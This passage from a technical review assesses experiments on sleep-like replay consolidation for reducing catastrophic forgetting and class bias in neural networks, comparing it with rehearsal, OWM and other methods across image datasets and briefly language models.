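The nearest thing to an independent test is *Online Continual Learning via Spiking Neural Networks with Sleep Enhanced Latent Replay* (2025), which uses a different method under a similar name. Its "sleep" phase, at the end of training, counters the bias towards recent classes by training the network on stored features from earlier images, with random noise added to each one. The paper adds noise because earlier work had found that noisy features help a network separate classes with few examples. But the method rehearses stored features with their labels, so its results can't show whether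 noise alone can bring a class back.

Two recent papers show how to make a better comparison. *Why the Brain Consolidates* (2026) compared an offline replay phase on MNIST with two ordinary ways of preventing overfitting, dropout and an information bottleneck, each at many strengths and with 50 random seeds. The offline phase gave a better combination of accuracy and generalisation than either method could reach at any strength. Delanois and colleagues, who developed SRC, tuned SRC and temperature scaling on the same validation images, then compared them on images that neither had used. Repeating their comparison with a fitted constant for each class in place of temperature scaling would provide the missing test for rare classes.

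## Experiments: the sleep phase after sequential training and in larger networks

Most of the evidence for SRC comes from networks that learn classes in sequence, the problem Maxim Bazhenov's group designed it for. Unlike the rare-class experiments, these tests compare SRC with other methods on the same network.

### Five tasks in a row

Tadros and colleagues trained a network for ten epochs on each pair of classes, followed by a sleep phase after each pair. For CIFAR-10, they first passed the images through frozen convolutional layers pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, so only the layers above them could forget or recover. In another test, a network learned all ten digits and then all ten kinds of clothing, with each output unit representing one digit and one kind of clothing.

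Two of the comparison methods were elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and orthogonal weight modification (OWM), which allows only weight changes that leave the network's responses to earlier inputs largely intact. The rehearsal network stored 0.75% of the old images, about 45 per digit, and gave old tasks their full share of the loss. The figures are averages over five runs with different starting weights and task orders.

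| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Digits, then clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 47.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 20.4% | 21.4% | 18.5% | 74.6% |
| OWM | 77.0% | 58.4% | 34.2% | 91.3% |
| SRC | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% | 61.3% |
| Rehearsal | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% | 83.1% |
| Rehearsal and SRC | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% | 83.2% |
| All data at once | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% | 90.1% |

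On MNIST, SRC closed a little over a third of the gap between the unprotected network and the one trained on everything at once, without using any old images. OWM, which does not store old images either, closed almost three quarters of the gap. Tadros and colleagues write that OWM "slightly surpasses" SRC on most tasks, which understates the 29-point difference on MNIST. SRC did better than OWM on CIFAR-10, by 10 points. SRC also has the practical advantage that it can start after the network has learned, whereas OWM has to run during learning.

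Rehearsing 45 stored images of each digit worked much better on MNIST than sleep alone. Adding sleep to rehearsal gained another 7 points on MNIST, 13 on Fashion-MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

The second stage in the last column has examples for all ten output units, so the bias against absent classes should be much weaker, although the shared hidden layers can still lose what they learned about digits. SRC compared least favourably with the other methods in this column, and adding it to rehearsal brought no improvement. One would expect this if SRC works mainly by correcting a bias towards recent labels.

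### Two halves of a bird dataset

CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, with only about 30 training images of each. Tadros and colleagues trained a network on 100 species and then on the other 100. They report results for each half separately, which shows how much performance on one half falls as the other recovers.

| Method | First 100 species | Last 100 species | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
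| No protection | 5.3% | 95.4% | 50.4% |
| OWM | 71.4% | 21.5% | 46.5% |
| SRC | 63.2% | 45.4% | 54.3% |
| Rehearsal | 42.3% | 51.5% | 46.9% |
| Rehearsal and SRC | 56.6% | 38.1% | 47.3% |
| All data at once | 85.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Sleep raised accuracy on the first half by 58 points and lowered it on the second by 50, so the average rose by only 4. The network after sleep is still better for anyone who needs to recognize all 200 species, and the harmonic mean of the two halves reflects this, rising from 10% to 53%. But most of the recovery on old classes was matched by a loss on new ones. Rehearsal was unlikely to work well here, because 0.75% of the first half is about 22 images, fewer than one per species.

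Of these experiments, CUB-200 also comes closest to showing recovery of classes with few examples. The network took its input from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so most of its information about what birds look like came from ImageNet. With such good features, 30 images per species were enough to learn from, and sleep could restore much of that learning.

### Sleep on top of stored images

Tadros and colleagues also combined SRC with iCaRL, a rehearsal method that keeps a fixed number of old images. iCaRL assigns a new image to the class whose stored images have the average activity closest to the new image's activity.

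| Stored images in total | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, iCaRL | 53.4% | 65.5% | 76.9% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, iCaRL and SRC | 70.0% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, iCaRL | 35.2% | 43.2% | 49.1% | 54.9% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10, iCaRL and SRC | 39.4% | 46.0% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 61.2% | 64.0% |

On MNIST the gain shrinks from 16.5 points with 50 stored images to nothing with 2,000. On CIFAR-10 it shrinks from 4 points to 1. The gains on Fashion-MNIST are between 0.5 and 4 points, often smaller than the spread between runs.

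The MNIST gains with small memories are some of the best evidence that SRC does more than shift logits. iCaRL does not use the logits to choose a label, so adding a constant to one of them would not change its predictions. If Tadros and colleagues kept iCaRL's labelling rule after sleep, the 16.5-point gain must have come from hidden activity that separates the digits better. Unfortunately, nobody has run the same test with a rare class.

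The practical value is less clear. In the small-sample MNIST results described earlier, a convolutional network trained on only 1,000 digits reached 96.8% accuracy. Someone who has kept 1,000 digits could therefore train a new network and beat the 91.1% that iCaRL and SRC reach together.

Tadros and colleagues also report that iCaRL with sleep needed fewer epochs to match ten epochs of iCaRL alone, saving 3.7 per task on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10. But they estimate that a sleep phase takes about as much computation as training on a task. Adding sleep therefore uses the equivalent of about ten epochs to save fewer than four, which isn't worthwhile unless the sleep phase can be made much more efficient. They think this is possible.

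### When the old task is also small

The long 2024 paper by Bazhenov and colleagues tests forgetting and data scarcity together in one experiment. The network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, using between 1% and 20% of the training images. The researchers varied the amount of data for each task independently. They ran a single sleep phase after the second task, with the same settings as in their other experiments, and repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST.

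Training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first to zero, except when the second task had very little data. Sleep then restored accuracy on the first task, except when the second had much more data than the first. After sleep, accuracy on the second task rose further on MNIST and fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST.

When both tasks had the same amount of data, their mean accuracy rose by 15 to 30% on MNIST and 5 to 15% on Fashion-MNIST. If these are percentage points and accuracy on the second task stayed the same, a 15-point rise in the mean would need a 30-point gain on the first. On MNIST the second task also improved, so it accounts for part of the rise.

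The exception matters because it is the part of the experiment that most resembles training with a rare class. At the extreme, the first task had 60 images per digit and the second had 1,200, a ratio of 20 to 1. According to the paper's abstract, sleep often improved performance on earlier tasks, especially those with limited data. This seems to hold only if the later task also had limited data.

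At least two things could cause the failure. The network may have barely learned the first task, since 300 images in batches of 64 give only about 15 weight updates over three epochs, compared with about 280 for the second task at 20%. Or the second task may have overwritten too much of the first, or left a bias too strong for a sleep phase of fixed length to undo. Sleep restored small first tasks when the second task was also small, which suggests that the ratio between the tasks' sizes matters, not only the size of the first. In that case a longer or stronger sleep phase might still help, but Bazhenov and colleagues did not vary it.

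This result seems to conflict with the single-digit experiment, where most rare digits improved at ratios of up to 10 to 1. But in that experiment the network trained on all ten digits together, so the rare digit still appeared in some of the last batches.

### Always rare and once common

A successful sleep phase in split MNIST shows that the weights still held much of what the network had learned from about 6,000 images of each digit, but it can't show that a network given 60 images of a digit ever learned as much.

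Sequential training is in one way a harder test than class imbalance, because it never stops pushing the network away from an absent class. If SRC can reduce that bias, it should also be able to reduce the weaker bias against a rare class. The harder part for rare classes is fixing the problems that remain after the bias is removed.

SRC also has weaker competitors after sequential training than under class imbalance if no earlier data was kept. A class that is absent from the last stage has no ready-made offset, and fitting one takes labelled images of that class. For a rare class, the offset can be computed directly from the known class counts. Beating elastic weight consolidation on split MNIST is therefore not evidence that SRC would beat logit adjustment on a long-tailed dataset.

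A small change to the usual design would test forgetting and class imbalance together. The network would first train on 60 images of 0 and 6,000 of 1, then continue through the other pairs as usual and go through the sleep phase, after which we could compare how far each of the two digits recovers. Both would be learned at the same stage by the same network and face the same amount of later interference, so any difference would come mostly from the number of images and how easy each digit is. Repeating the experiment with 0 and 1 swapped would control for the difference in difficulty.

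### One sleep after several tasks

Tadros and colleagues ran a sleep phase after every task. In 2026 Bazhenov and colleagues tested whether a single sleep phase was enough after the network had learned two, three, four or five tasks in a row. They averaged ten runs for each number of tasks.

The networks forgot earlier tasks almost completely each time they learned a new one, and the single sleep phase then restored much of the lost accuracy. Average accuracy after sleep declined gradually as the number of tasks grew, but on CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply from two tasks to three and then mostly levelled off.

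Some of this decline would occur without forgetting, because the network chooses among four digits after two tasks and among ten after five. Even a network trained on all the tasks at once would do a little worse on the longer sequence. The unprotected baseline also falls, from about 50% after two tasks to about 20% after five, because it gets only the last task right. The useful measure is how much of the gap between the baseline and joint training sleep closes at each sequence length.

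The order of the tasks affected which ones recovered best but not the average across tasks, and the most recent tasks did not always recover best. Bazhenov and colleagues infer that a task suffers more from overlap with other tasks than from its age. But they did not measure overlap, and in Tamajo and colleagues' rehearsal experiments, how closely old classes resembled the new ones was a poor predictor of forgetting.

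The gradual decline still matters for anyone using a sleep phase. González and colleagues concluded from their brain model that sleep must come before new training completely erases the old memory. In these networks, performance on an old task could still partly recover after training on four later tasks.

### Recurrent networks

Kubo, Delanois and Bazhenov (2025), in *Toward Lifelong Learning in Equilibrium Propagation*, applied SRC to recurrent networks, in which the output layer also feeds back into the hidden layer. The network first settles into a steady pattern of activity for an image. A small push then moves the output towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to the difference between the activity before and after the push. The network again learned five tasks of two classes each, with a sleep phase after each task.

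| Dataset | No protection | 2% of old data stored | SRC | SRC and 2% stored | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% | 31.2% | 64.7% | 67.8% | 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.7% | 50.9% | 87.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 19.9% | 22.6% | 48.4% | 50.3% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.6% | 43.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 58.2% | 67.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

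The gain on MNIST is larger than in the feedforward networks of Tadros and colleagues. Kubo and colleagues describe their results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as comparable to or better than OWM's, but OWM is about 12 points ahead on both in their table.

They beat OWM on CIFAR-10, 81% to 34%, but the comparison is unfair. Their CIFAR-10 images first passed through a network already trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and their ImageNet images through one trained on ImageNet. The OWM figure comes from Tadros and colleagues, whose frozen layers were trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Even when trained on all the data at once, that older network reached only 72%, against 92% for the recurrent one. The result does show that sleep can work very well when the input already separates the classes and only the layers above have forgotten them.

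Kubo and colleagues report that rehearsal needed at least 15% of the old data, around 900 images per digit, to match SRC, which used no stored data. But their rehearsal baseline looks weak. It reached 31% on MNIST with about 120 stored images per digit, while Tadros and colleagues reached 80% with 45. The most likely reason is that Tadros and colleagues gave the old tasks more weight in the loss, a correction that Kubo and colleagues don't mention. Without it, each new digit would outweigh each old one by 50 to 1. The 15% figure also comes from a single task order.

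Kubo and colleagues also used old data to tune SRC's settings. Their genetic algorithm scored each candidate by its average accuracy over all tasks on a tenth of the training data, five times as much labelled data as the 2% rehearsal network could keep. Settings that work on one dataset might transfer to another where no old data remain, but Kubo and colleagues tuned separately for each kind of network.

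In their confusion matrices for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most predictions before the last sleep phase go to the most recently trained pair of classes, and afterwards many are correct again. Each matrix averages six runs in which the order of the classes could vary, so it doesn't describe any single network, and a class that one run lost entirely could look half recovered.

In a simpler test with two tasks, the network learned 0s and 1s, then 2s and 3s. Before the second sleep phase, it still got about 19% of the first task right, but nearly all of those correct answers were 1s and it had forgotten the 0s. Both digits had plenty of training images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

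### Convolutional and larger networks

Delanois and colleagues applied sleep to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks that had finished training on balanced data and had forgotten nothing, so their study tests only whether sleep does harm. Of the eight networks, only GoogLeNet lost more than a point of accuracy. The standard version lost 9.6 points, while one with two extra hidden layers lost 0.1, so SRC seems to be safest when it is applied to several fully connected layers.

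The GoogLeNet result is odd because Delanois and colleagues say they chose the sleep settings for accuracy on validation images, and they could have chosen settings so weak that sleep changed almost nothing. Perhaps they also selected for better confidence estimates, which did improve.

They report no per-class accuracy, so individual classes could have changed even where the average was stable. The CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images per class, and a drop of 0.1 points is a net loss of ten images out of 10,000. After sleep, the network could have classified 20 fewer images correctly in one class and 20 more in another, with no change in the average. For GoogLeNet, the loss comes to about 2,400 of the 25,000 test images, and per-class results would show whether it was spread evenly or concentrated in a few hundred classes.

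*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Networks Through Sleep-Like Replay* (Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) applied SRC to the convolutional layers themselves, to help networks cope with blurred or noisy images. Because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, the method added up the weight changes from all positions at each step.

Sleep helped with most kinds of noise but not with blur on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 72% to 57% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 93% on MNIST. Retraining only the fully connected layers, with labels, brought accuracy back to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST. So the filters still carried most of the information, but the fully connected layers no longer matched them.

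Averaged over clean and distorted images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 27% to 32% after sleep and retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on distorted images reached 56%, but Delanois and colleagues argue for sleep because fine-tuning requires knowing the distortions in advance. For a rare class, the equivalent of this fine-tuning would be training on more images of the class, which are not available.

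If sleep in the lower layers does damage that only labelled retraining can repair, the retraining would have to use balanced batches or a corrected loss, and it would then be hard to tell how much of any gain on rare classes came from sleep.

### Offline phases from other groups

Most work outside San Diego uses a different kind of offline phase. Zhang and colleagues list several wake–sleep systems, including some with separate stages modelled on REM and non-REM sleep. The one they describe in most detail, sleep-enhanced latent replay, trains only on stored features during its sleep phase. Like SIESTA, it is a form of rehearsal, so results from either method can't confirm that noise and a local rule are enough.

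*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) describes an offline phase that replays no old data and prevents forgetting instead of reversing it. After each task, the phase passes that task's training data through the network once more, without computing gradients, and records the average input pattern and average answer state of each class. These records constrain later training. When a new class nearly duplicates an old one, training pushes the new class's probability towards a share that depends on the network's experience with both classes, instead of towards 1, which stops the new class from taking over the whole region. If experience here means the number of images, a rare old class would get only a small share, so the rule could preserve an existing imbalance.

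Trappe (2026), in *Phasor Agents*, studied small networks of coupled oscillators that mark possible weight changes while they are active and apply them offline. Separating the two phases extended the range of stable learning by 67%, and an offline replay stage raised the success rate in mazes by 45.5 percentage points. Trappe thinks the offline phase helps mainly by keeping the oscillators from all synchronising. These results independently support the general idea of learning in two phases, but the tasks are very different from recognising a class the network has forgotten.

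### Language models

Researchers have also begun to try consolidation on language models, using quite different methods. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026), in *Discovery by Dreaming*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They made synthetic training data from earlier conversations and mixed it into later training. The replay portion consisted of paraphrases of old examples. Because the model trained on new data at the same time, this was closer to rehearsal than to an offline phase.

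In an early experiment, replay alone appeared to lower performance by 21.4%, but that result came from a single random seed and the conditions did not match those of the comparison. Zahn and colleagues now list it as superseded. They repeated the test under matched conditions with three seeds and three kinds of synthetic data, and the worst result was a loss of 1.8 points, with an uncertainty of 4.4. Replay showed no clear benefit or harm, but the test could have missed an effect of up to about 5 points in either direction.

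There was a gain only with material that linked different fields and only when the set of added weights was large enough. Under those conditions, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 5.6 points on average, with gains in all five seeds. Training on the same material with random pairings gave a gain of 1.7 points. Doubling the training time removed the gain, and models with about 70 billion parameters showed none. Among other small models, a Qwen model improved in all nine runs and a Mistral model got worse in all nine.

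Zahn and colleagues also summarise "Sleep", a method by Behrouz and colleagues in which a language model first takes in knowledge from smaller networks and then practises on a curriculum it generates for itself. On a test of absorbing new facts, the full method scored 46.2, compared with 36.2 without the self-generated practice and 31.9 for the untreated model. Practice that goes beyond the original text seems to help on this test.

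Language is well suited to testing for an effect on rare classes, because a few words are extremely common and most are rare. Zahn and colleagues scored broad kinds of task, such as recall and robustness to unusual requests, so their results don't show whether the model improved on words or facts that were rare in training.
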